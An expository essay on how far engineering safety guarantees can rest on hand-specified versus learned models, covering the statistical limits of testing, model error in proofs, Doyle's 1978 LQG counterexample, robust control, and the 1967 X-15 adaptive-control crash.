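# How much safety assurance should rest on hand-specified models and how much on learned ones

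## What a safety guarantee assumes about the system

In engineering, a safety guarantee is a proved or statistically supported statement that a system will stay safe, given stated assumptions. Engineers write such guarantees for autopilots and reactor shutdown software, and have tried to write them for driverless cars. Some researchers now want them for large AI systems. The assumptions always include a model, which is a description of how the system behaves. People can write the model from what they know of physics, wiring or code, estimate it from data, or combine the two approaches. Control engineers have long argued about how much safety should rest on each kind of model, and the same argument has now resumed over AI.

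### A car on cruise control

Control engineers call the system they want to control the plant. With cruise control, the plant is the car. A sensor measures the car's speed, and a computer compares it with the speed the driver has set and adjusts the throttle. The car's speed changes and the sensor measures it again, which completes a feedback loop. A draft of the textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes a version in which the throttle depends on both the present speed error and the accumulated past errors, so the controller responds even to a small shortfall if it persists.

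A loop is stable if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. When Åström and Murray simulated their car meeting a 3-degree hill at various weights, gears and speeds, the largest speed error ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second, and the car recovered in about 15 seconds. On the same hill, an unstable loop would correct too late, then overcorrect in the other direction, and the corrections would keep growing. Feedback can cause this instability in a car that would be stable without it.

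A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that combine machine learning with control theory, explains that a system that respects its limits now may already be in a state from which it must break them later. Proving safety therefore means finding a set of states that the system can stay inside for good, which requires a model to predict the system's behaviour.

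### Where the model comes from

A hand-specified model of the car might combine Newton's second law with the engine's torque curve and the slope of the road. For a learned model, someone would record throttle and speed over many drives and fit a function that predicts the next speed from the current ones. A grey-box model keeps Newton's law and lets the data supply the mass, or a correction for whatever the law leaves out. Schoellig and colleagues put all three into one line:

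$$\hat f(x,u) = \hat f_n(x,u) + \hat f_l(x,u)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant (the speed), $u$ is the input (the throttle), $\hat f_n$ is the part of the model from prior knowledge and $\hat f_l$ is the part learned from data. The model is wholly learned if $\hat f_n$ is zero and wholly hand-specified if $\hat f_l$ is zero.

Hand-specified and learned models are less separate than they look in the equation, because people have to specify parts of a learned model too. Fitting a regression requires choosing which terms to include. Using a Gaussian process, a method that estimates a whole function along with its own uncertainty, requires choosing in advance how smooth the function should be and what the noise looks like. Schoellig and colleagues warn that, for one regression method, the resulting guarantee is overconfident if the chosen terms are wrong. Model-free reinforcement learning,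 in which a controller improves by trial and error with no model of the plant, is at the far end of their comparison, and they list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic".

### Right equations with wrong numbers, and wrong equations

Every guarantee is conditional on its model. A nominal guarantee holds if the model is exactly right. A robust guarantee holds for every plant in an uncertainty set, a collection of possible plants that the designer specifies in advance. A stochastic guarantee holds with some probability, given a distribution for the disturbances. The robust and stochastic conditions are easier to meet than the nominal one, but someone still has to choose the set or the distribution, and the real plant may not fit that choice.

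A plant can differ from its model in two ways. The mismatch is parametric if the equations have the right form but the wrong numbers. Åström and Murray ran one cruise controller on cars of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kilograms, and all three reached the new speed within about five seconds. The mismatch is structural if the form of the equations is wrong. The simple car model omits combustion in the engine and the slight delay while the engine's computer runs its calculations, and changing the mass in the model cannot account for either. Engineers call such omissions unmodelled dynamics.

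Parametric mismatch is fairly easy to investigate, since the engineer can rerun the analysis with different parameter values. Structural mismatch is harder because the engineer would need to know what the model leaves out. A partial remedy is to allow for extra dynamics of unknown form but limited size. For one cruise controller, Åström and Murray calculate that the car may deviate from the model by up to about 87% at the most sensitive frequency before stability is no longer guaranteed. This allowance is the controller's margin, and a controller that is optimal for its model can have almost none. The calculation also assumes that the deviation is linear and stable.

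A model can fit recorded data closely and still, because of a small omission, be badly wrong about what the plant will do once a controller acts on it. Åström and Murray compare two systems. In the first, a steady input of 1 raises the output to 100 over a few seconds. The second is identical except for two additional lags of 0.025 seconds each. Without feedback, their responses look almost the same on a graph. With the same simple feedback around each, the first settles and the second oscillates with growing swings. Feedback makes the first system respond in about a hundredth of a second, so lags of 0.025 seconds are no longer negligible. The reverse can also happen. In another of their pairs, one system settles without feedback and the other's output grows without limit, yet with feedback the two behave almost identically.

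### What testing alone can show

One might hope to avoid all this by running the system many times and counting the failures. Suppose that it fails with probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

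$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean runs therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.003. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applies this rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on how many patients each series included.

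The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, the usual requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one machine. Driverless cars face the same problem with deaths per mile, though that target is less extreme. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

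Butler and Finelli accept that tests could run faster than real time for a system that takes one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it, which would cut the wait to about 16 months. A flight controller takes ten or more inputs per second, so it has no such idle time to skip. Faster tests that use a simulated aircraft also rely on a model, which testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

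Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, the chance of another $t$ hours without failure after $t_0$ failure-free hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An observer with stronger prior beliefs can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to begin the test already more or less believing in the million.

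*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no failure has yet occurred, analysts should use everything they know, and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in further calculations. Drug regulators' guidance, for example, prescribes the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this rule can overstate how often some of these side effects occur. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because 3/n is an upper bound and a poor best estimate. But for a new aircraft or reactor, much of the prior knowledge will come from a model.

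Relying on test results also means assuming that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. Claims that go beyond the test record usually need a stronger assumption, such as that failures are independent. One popular scheme has three teams write the same program separately and uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the trio, running once a second, fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the hourly chance of failure could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence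 would predict.

### What a proof alone can show

A proof has the opposite weakness. It can support one in a billion or any other number, but as Littlewood and Strigini note, it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the product itself is out in the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows for the risk. They were writing about global catastrophes, but the argument is just the law of total probability and applies to any guarantee:

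$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure}\mid\text{model right})\,P(\text{model right}) + P(\text{failure}\mid\text{model wrong})\,P(\text{model wrong})$$

A safety proof supplies only the first factor. Suppose it gives one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and a 10% chance of failure if it is. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) = 10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 0.1\times 0.001 \approx 10^{-4}$$

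or about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the proved figure. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would make no visible difference. To lower the risk, one has to make the model less likely to be wrong, or arrange for less to go wrong when it is.

The inputs here are invented, so the answer is only as reliable as they are. Ord and colleagues use a more lenient pair in their example, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and get a result of just over one in a million. They concede that the chance of disaster given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate. There is slightly more evidence for the chance of a flaw. They cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Papers are a loose proxy for engineering models, and the estimate includes some fraud,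 but it misses flaws that nobody noticed.

I think their historical cases are better evidence of how models go wrong than of how often. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Expert physicists who knew the stakes made this structural mismatch, and the fallout killed a fisherman. Another case is the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which relied on an argument of some 30 steps. The collider had run for five years before anyone noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence without accounting for the fact that no one could have observed the alternative. The corrected bound on the risk was lower than the original. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the chance of failure given a wrong model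 needs its own estimate.

Every model is wrong about something, so Ord and colleagues ask only that a model be adequate, meaning accurate enough for its purpose. Margins help because a guarantee that covers a wide uncertainty set is more likely to cover the real plant. But they don't protect against calculation errors, which are neither parametric nor structural mismatch. For example, NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

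If the proved probability of harm is moderate, doubt about the model means that the true risk could equally be higher or lower than the proof implies. If the proved figure is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be far higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which a physicist at the European laboratory CERN mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ when speaking about the chance of a black-hole disaster at its Large Hadron Collider. It is hard to believe that anyone understands the underlying physics well enough to justify a figure that small.

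A second objection is that, because no model is ever certain, the argument would make every guarantee inadequate. Ord and colleagues answer that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail together. They praise a later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. That seems right, though the caveat from the three programming teams applies here too, since people who share the same training and theories may well make the same mistake. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) write that, for software, more evidence should raise confidence in a claim, but there is rarely enough to remove doubt completely.

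Tests and proofs can still support each other when the safety claim is more modest. Testers can check a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000 failure-free runs. Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear industry's guidelines never let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to get the rest of their safety from separate equipment. Much stronger claims rest mostly on the model, and anyone relying on such a claim needs to know what people specified by hand, what they estimated from data, what the guarantee assumed about the system, and what happened when the system ran.

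## An optimal controller with no margin for error: Doyle's 1978 example

By the 1970s, control theorists could take a hand-specified model of a plant and compute the best controller for it. Their method, linear quadratic Gaussian control (LQG), came with a proof that no other controller would do better on average. In 1978 John Doyle, an engineer working for Honeywell, showed that such a controller could become unstable if one number in the model was off by a tiny amount.

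### The regulator and the filter

LQG combines two components. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) chooses the input when the controller knows the whole state of the plant. Write the plant as $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the input. The designer picks a cost

$$J=\int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right)dt$$

in which $Q$ sets the penalty for deviations and $R$ the penalty for effort. Solving a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives the cheapest rule, which is just a fixed set of gains: $u=-Fx$. In a car on cruise control, a large $Q$ would bring the speed back quickly and a large $R$ would go easy on the throttle.

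Few real systems have a sensor for every component of the state. The Kalman filter estimates the whole state from a noisy measurement $y$ of part of it:

$$\dot{\hat x} = A\hat x + Bu + K(y - C\hat x)$$

The filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant. It corrects its estimate in proportion to the gap between the actual measurement and the predicted measurement $C\hat x$, with a gain $K$ that is large if the designer expects strong disturbances and good sensors. LQG then applies the regulator's gains to the estimate, $u=-F\hat x$. A theorem called the separation principle guarantees that one can design the filter and the regulator independently and still get the optimal controller.

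So LQG control uses the model twice. The designer calculates the gains from it, and the controller runs a copy of it while operating.

### What the regulator guarantees

Engineers had long summarised a loop's tolerance for error with two numbers. The gain margin is the range of $m$ over which the loop stays stable when the actuator is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can take before it becomes unstable. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the US military's reasons for requiring both in piloted aircraft: errors in the mathematical model, wear, manufacturing tolerances and maintenance mistakes.

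The regulator by itself does very well on both. Imagine cutting the loop at the actuator, sending in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ and recording what comes back. A complex number $g(j\omega)$ describes the result, with its size giving the amplification and its angle the shift in timing. Instability threatens if $g=-1$, because the feedback then reinforces the wave instead of opposing it. Rudolf Kalman proved that an LQR loop with one input satisfies

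$$|1+g(j\omega)|\ge 1 \quad\text{at every frequency}$$

so $g$ never enters the circle of radius 1 around the point $-1$. Multiplying the loop gain by $m$ causes trouble only where $g=-1/m$, and that point lies inside the forbidden circle for every $m$ above one half. The actuator can therefore lose up to half its strength or gain any amount. A similar argument gives the phase margin. Any $g$ of size 1 outside the circle is at least 60 degrees away from $-1$.

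With several actuators, Lehtomaki and colleagues guarantee these margins only if the effort penalty treats each actuator separately, and they construct a regulator with almost no margin when it doesn't. The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a regulator that acts in discrete time steps and tolerates arbitrarily little extra gain, even though it measures the full state.

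Before Doyle's example, many people hoped that LQG would have margins similar to the regulator's. Athans (1975), writing with his student Poh Kam Wong, observed that researchers had neglected robustness, though LQG designs worked very well when the models were somewhat accurate. There were already bad signs. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Lehtomaki and colleagues mention that the submarine's depth-keeping loop became unstable when one of its two actuators reached its limit. An actuator at its limit cannot respond to further commands, so its effective gain falls towards zero, and even the regulator's guarantee only covers gain reductions of up to half.

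### Doyle's plant

Doyle's plant has two states, one input and one measurement:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w,\qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w,\qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$ and $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1. The number $m$ is the true actuator gain divided by the modelled gain, so the designer assumes $m=1$. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The optimal controller minimises the time average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$.

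For this plant, the Riccati equation for the regulator reduces to $f^2-4f=q$, and the optimal input is

$$u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2),\qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$$

The filter's equation mirrors the controller's, adding $d\,(y-\hat x_1)$ to the rate of change of both estimates, with $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. Penalizing deviations more heavily increases $f$, and assuming stronger disturbances increases $d$.

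Suppose first that sensors measure both states, so the regulator needs no filter. Whether deviations die out depends on the roots of the loop's characteristic polynomial, here $s^2+(mf-2)s+1$. The loop is stable for every $m$ above $2/f$. Since $f$ is more than 4, the actuator can lose at least half its strength without causing instability, as Kalman's result guarantees. With $f=10$ it can lose almost 80%. No increase in its strength causes instability.

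With only $x_1$ measured, the loop contains the plant's two states and the filter's two estimates. The polynomial becomes

$$s^4+(d+f-4)s^3+(df-2d-2f+6)s^2+[\,d+f-4+2(m-1)df\,]s+[\,1+(1-m)df\,]$$

A stable loop needs every coefficient to be positive. Only the last two depend on $m$, and they give the conditions

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+(1-m)df>0$$

Take $q=\sigma=60$. The square roots are then 8, so $d=f=10$ and $df=100$. The first condition becomes $16+200(m-1)>0$, or $m>0.92$. The second becomes $1+100(1-m)>0$, or $m<1.01$. An actuator 1% stronger than modelled therefore brings the loop to the edge of instability, and anything beyond that pushes it over. (Positive coefficients are necessary but not sufficient. The full stability test raises the lower limit slightly, to 0.93.)

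The failure is slow. If the actuator is 2% too strong and time is measured in seconds, deviations keep doubling about every 16 seconds, whereas in the uncontrolled plant they double in under a second.

The upper limit is $1+1/(df)$, so it approaches 1 as the designer raises $q$ and $\sigma$. The lower limit hardly moves at first, then also approaches 1. The ranges below come from the full stability test.

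| $q=\sigma$ | $d=f$ | Range of $m$ with a stable loop |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 0.924 to 1.063 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.9903 to 1.0001 |

Even the best row would be a poor result for an aircraft or a chemical plant. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a version for controllers that act in discrete steps, with a gain range of 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase margin of 0.07 degrees.

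The trouble comes from the copy of the model inside the filter. Let $e=x-\hat x$ be the error in the estimate. Leaving out the noise, it obeys

$$\dot e=(A-KC)\,e+(m-1)Bu$$

If $m=1$, the last term vanishes and the error dies away whatever the controller does, so the two components can be designed separately. If $m$ is anything else, each command adds to the error, the error distorts the estimate, and the distorted estimate changes the next command. This loop gets stronger as $df$ grows, but the design calculations leave it out because they set $m=1$. A regulator that measures the whole state has no such loop because it doesn't use an internal copy of the system.

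Engineers commonly assumed stronger disturbances, or put less weight on control effort, as rough ways to make a design less sensitive. Doyle noted the irony that both changes make the design in his example more fragile.

### Whether sensible designs have this problem

The full abstract of Doyle's paper on guaranteed margins for LQG controllers is "There are none." This means that no margin holds for all LQG controllers, though a particular controller may still be robust. For any particular LQG problem, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a bound on how much model error the controller can tolerate. The bound depends on the plant, the weights and the noise, so it has to be calculated separately for each problem.

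Lee and colleagues call their version of the example contrived, with no obvious physical application. But they also give a version with a plant that is stable on its own, so the plant's instability does not explain the problem. They say similar sensitivity appears in real systems that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. In their version, the problem gets worse as the sensor gets better, because the optimal controller acts more aggressively when the sensor is more precise.

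Sigurd Skogestad, a Norwegian control engineer, asked Doyle whether poor margins had stopped being a problem because engineers choose reasonable weights. He wrote that industry now uses LQG almost everywhere, in the form of model predictive control, which re-solves an optimisation problem as the plant runs, yet hardly anyone mentions poor margins.

Skogestad thought the oddest feature of the example was that the same disturbance hits both states at once. He moved the disturbance so that it entered only where the actuator acts. With $\sigma=1$ this barely helped, and the gain range was 0.91 to 1.08. With $\sigma$ at a million, the range widened to between 0.52 and 6.05, and the phase margin rose to 51 degrees. He also tried a simple controller of the kind used in cruise control, with an added term for the rate of change, and tuned it with a standard recipe. That system stayed stable even if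 the gain fell to a third or rose without limit.

Assuming a disturbance a million times stronger than the sensor noise is an example of a technique called loop transfer recovery. The designer deliberately exaggerates the disturbance beyond that of any real plant so that the filter relies more on its sensor than on its model. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), Doyle's counterexample led to much of the research in the 1980s on recovering the regulator's margins. Lee and colleagues note that the resulting controller is no longer optimal for the actual noise.

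A controller can also perform well and still have a thin margin for error. *You are not fair with LQG!*, a web page for a textbook that Skogestad co-wrote, discusses an objection by Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University. The book had shown LQG doing badly on one plant, and Lindberg produced a design that followed changes in the target well. The page first conceded the point, adding that a good engineer could probably make any method work on a plant with one input and one output. A correction in 2005 withdrew much of that concession because Lindberg had improved only the response to a new target. The feedback part of his controller was identical to the book's, and its robustness was just as poor.

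The best evidence that sensible weights are not enough comes from LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) designed LQG controllers for the loop that keeps LIGO's mirrors aligned. They fitted the noise models to measurements and based the weights on two measures of the observatory's performance, how much the mirrors move and how far away it can detect merging neutron stars. Every LQG controller they computed had a phase margin below 10 degrees, while the usual minimum is 30.

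LIGO is an unusual plant. Its noise varies by 8 to 12 orders of magnitude across frequencies, and unlike an aircraft, it rarely has a natural penalty on control effort to restrain an aggressive controller. So Skogestad may well be right about most of industry, but nobody chose these weights to make LQG perform poorly.

### Designing for a set of plants

The response to these failures became known as robust control, in which the designer looks for a controller that is stable for every plant in an uncertainty set. A common way to write the set is

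$$P = P_0(1+\Delta)$$

where $P_0$ is the model and $\Delta$ is any stable error below a chosen size. In Doyle's example $\Delta=m-1$. Gain margins fit the same scheme. In the lecture notes MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*, a gain margin of 2 corresponds to errors from −50% to +100%.

The main tool for checking such a set is the small-gain theorem. Treat $\Delta$ as a separate block, and let $M$ be the most that the rest of the loop can amplify a signal on its way from the output of that block back to its input. If both parts are stable and $M$ times the size of $\Delta$ is less than 1, a signal shrinks on each trip around the loop, so the loop is stable. For Doyle's controller with $d=f=10$, $M$ is 100, and an error of 0.9% passes the test:

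$$100\times 0.009 = 0.9 < 1$$

An error of 1% does not. Applying the theorem requires knowing only the size of the error, not its form. The 87% allowance for the cruise controller comes from the same reasoning.

Because of this generality, the test cannot certify an actuator 5% weaker than modelled, although Doyle's loop is stable in that case. This caution is justified if the set includes every error of that size. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, explains that the small-gain methods of the 1960s gave only a sufficient condition for stability. Robust control theorists identified the sets for which the condition is also necessary, so if the test fails, some plant in the set is unstable.

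H-infinity design builds the test into the choice of controller. LQG minimises the average effect of random noise over all frequencies, which allows a tall, narrow peak at one frequency, whereas H-infinity design limits the highest peak. If a designer can hold $M$ to 2, the loop tolerates every stable error smaller than 50%. George Zames introduced the method in 1981, partly to make engineers pay attention to uncertainty about the plant.

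Checking gains one at a time, as the military specification prescribed, can miss instabilities in plants with several uncertain parts. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with two loops, in which the second actuator also strongly affects the first state. Both gains could rise without limit, even together, and the system would stay stable. The general test certifies only gains between 0.93 and 1.08, because it also allows for commands leaking from one channel to the other. That caution is warranted if such leaks can happen, since a leak of just over 8% in the wrong direction makes the system unstable.

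The right answer depends on which errors are physically possible. The structured singular value, which Doyle introduced in 1982, lets the designer specify these errors by listing their separate sources and where each enters the loop. It is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest combination of errors that would destabilise the loop. Safonov and Fan note that the standard method of calculating it is exact for up to three uncertain blocks of one common type. With more blocks, engineers can usually calculate only bounds.

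### What the margin costs, and who sets it

A controller that must work for every plant in a set usually does worse on the nominal plant than one designed for that plant alone. Doyle says of H-infinity design, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." The method treats noise as if it were concentrated at the worst frequency, which is seldom true of real noise. In return, designers could use the same mathematics for noise and model error. Later researchers tried to treat noise realistically again while keeping the protection against model error.

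MacMillan and McCuller took this mixed approach with LIGO. They searched for the LQG-style controller with the least noise, subject to a cap on the loop's peak amplification. A cap of about 1.27 guarantees a phase margin of 45 degrees, and they reached roughly that figure. The noise rose steadily as they tightened the cap, but LIGO's existing hand-tuned controller was some way from the best available trade-off. They calculated that a new design with the same phase margin could cut the loss of detection range about tenfold and the mirror motion about fourfold.

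No theorem determines where the cap should be. MacMillan and McCuller computed a family of controllers and left the choice to whoever runs the instrument. In military aviation, the customer writes minimum margins into the specification. A small set of plant models may leave out the real plant, but if the set is too large, the controller will be sluggish or no controller will satisfy the requirement. Designers can calculate how much error a loop can tolerate, but they need knowledge of the actual hardware to find out how much error there is. They can also estimate the set from data. Another option is an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself as it runs but has its own hazards.

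In 1978 Doyle concluded that LQG designers, like engineers using older methods, had to test the margins of each design. By 1996 he went further, writing that the regulator's celebrated guarantees were "of no practical value" and that the idea of guaranteed margins was "a bit silly". *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) still treats such guarantees as useful. It compares two flight controllers with equally large margins at the actuators in the case studied, and cites as an advantage of the LQR-based one that its margins hold at every flight condition a production design must cover. The guarantee does not apply at the sensors, where the paper calculates the margins separately. The gain on the yaw-rate measurement can rise about 40-fold before the loop becomes unstable, which is ample, but establishing this required a calculation for that particular design.

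## The X-15 crash of 1967 and two explanations of it

An adaptive controller adjusts itself as it runs, so it should be able to handle a much wider range of systems than a robust controller can. In the 1960s NASA and the US Air Force tried one, the Honeywell MH-96, on the third of their three X-15s, rocket planes that flew to the edge of space. On 15 November 1967 that aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Engineers still disagree about how much the adaptation was to blame.

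### A controller that looked for its own limit

A bomber released the X-15 at about 14 km, and the plane climbed under rocket power to as much as 108 km, then glided back. Its tail surfaces produced great force in thick air and almost none at the top of the climb. Engineers usually compensate for this by changing the controller's gains according to a table, which requires air-data sensors and good knowledge of the aerodynamics.

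The MH-96 needed no table. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and a simple hand-specified model turned the command into the response the designers wanted, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller compared this with the rate measured by a gyroscope, multiplied the difference by a gain $K$ and moved the surfaces accordingly. If $L$ is the rotational acceleration that each degree of surface movement produces, the aircraft responds in the same way at every height as long as

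$$K \times L \approx \text{constant}$$

The MH-96 found $K$ without measuring $L$, by a method Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A control loop of this kind starts to oscillate if its gain is high enough, and the designers knew the frequency at which this one would do so. A filter isolated that frequency band in the signal to the control surfaces, and a circuit compared the size of the oscillation with a fixed reference. Motors raised the gain when the oscillation was smaller than the reference and lowered it when the oscillation was larger. This was meant to keep the gain close to its critical value, the point at which the loop becomes unstable. The MH-96 therefore deliberately ran with almost no gain margin, although military specifications required one.

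The controller estimated only one number for each axis of rotation. People had specified everything else, including the desired response, the frequency band, the reference level, the limits on the gain, and the filters that kept the controller from shaking the tail.

### The record before the accident

The MH-96 first flew on the X-15 in December 1961, and the accident flight was its 65th. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), only two lasting failures affected its performance in that time, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Technicians once coated one side of the horizontal tail with half an inch of heat-resistant material, and the handling did not change. In a simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

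Pilots rated the adaptive aircraft about the same as the two X-15s with fixed gains, except in thin air, where they rated it higher. During re-entry, its high gain damped out oscillations before the air thickened, while the fixed-gain aircraft were usually still oscillating then. One pilot called it "vastly superior" for ballistic flight and re-entry, but he partly credited features that a fixed-gain controller could also have had, such as automatic attitude hold. Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptive systems had not substantially improved handling overall.

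There were also warnings about the gain, which was away from its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contain some oscillation in the chosen band, and each could drive the gain down. This did little harm in the atmosphere, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. It was more dangerous for the gain to rise past its critical value, which could happen when a large, slow signal saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation.

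The tail surfaces could also move no faster than 26 degrees per second. Engineers found this limit on the simulator before the first flight. They restricted the flow in the servos, which pass the electronic commands on to the surfaces, to bring the speeds of the servos and surfaces closer together, but the servos could still move faster than the surfaces. On two flights before the accident, pitch control used up all the available movement, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll because the same surfaces controlled both. NASA reports that a fairly modest pitch command set off one of these incidents, partly because the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, so that even small inputs could saturate the electronics.

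### The last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence by the clock.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from the bomber and starts its climb |
| 10:31:07 | At about 27 km, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod begins to arc, disturbing the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
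| 10:31:40 | A planned rocking of the wings goes too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
| 10:33:05 | Past the peak, he switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45-degree dive |
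| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces start to oscillate at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Thompson and Welsh explain how the gain affected the small rockets that steered the X-15 where the air was too thin for its tail. The MH-96 switched these rockets on and off automatically, treating high gain as a sign of thin air. They came on when the average gain passed 90% of maximum and went off when it fell below 60%. Electrical noise from the experiment kept pushing the gain down, so the automatic rockets were off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and Adams had no light to show this. If they had been on, they would have resisted the drift in heading.

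When he took over manually, he apparently misread his attitude display, which was in a mode pilots seldom used, and turned the aircraft further the wrong way. It was flying sideways by the time it had fallen to about 73 km, and it began to spin. Once it was turning faster than 20 degrees per second, a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope cut off the yaw damper.

In the spin, by contrast, all three gains rose to maximum because the pilot's large commands and the fast rotation hid the signals that normally reduced them. Adams came out of the spin at about 37 km and dived into thickening air. The pitch gain should have fallen there, but it stayed too high and the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, which left no effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the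 oscillation began.

### The first explanation: an adaptive law without a proof

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. Eighty seconds into the simulated flight, they cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin. They concluded that the change had made the aircraft too different from the model used to design the controller, and that adjusting the gain could not compensate. In their view, the MH-96 lacked a proof of stability that modern theory could supply.

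Their replacement starts with a linear quadratic regulator, calculated from the aerodynamic model at ten points along the flight path. An adaptive part then adjusts several parameters to make the damaged aircraft respond like the undamaged one. If a control surface reaches the end of its travel, the adaptive law ignores the part of the error this causes, because adjusting the parameters cannot correct it. In simulation, the new controller completed the mission despite the 80% loss. Dydek and colleagues called it "provably correct" and wrote that with it, all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception".

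That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which was a simulation of one typical high-altitude mission, with and without one failure. The thesis behind the work, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007), gives more detail about the proof. The adaptive controller is provably stable for a linear plant after any partial loss of effectiveness. It is not provably stable on the full nonlinear model of the X-15, so Dydek had to find its limits by making the simulated failures worse until the controller failed. He also found that fast adaptation made the system less tolerant of time delays, an example of the trouble adaptive laws can have with dynamics missing from their models.

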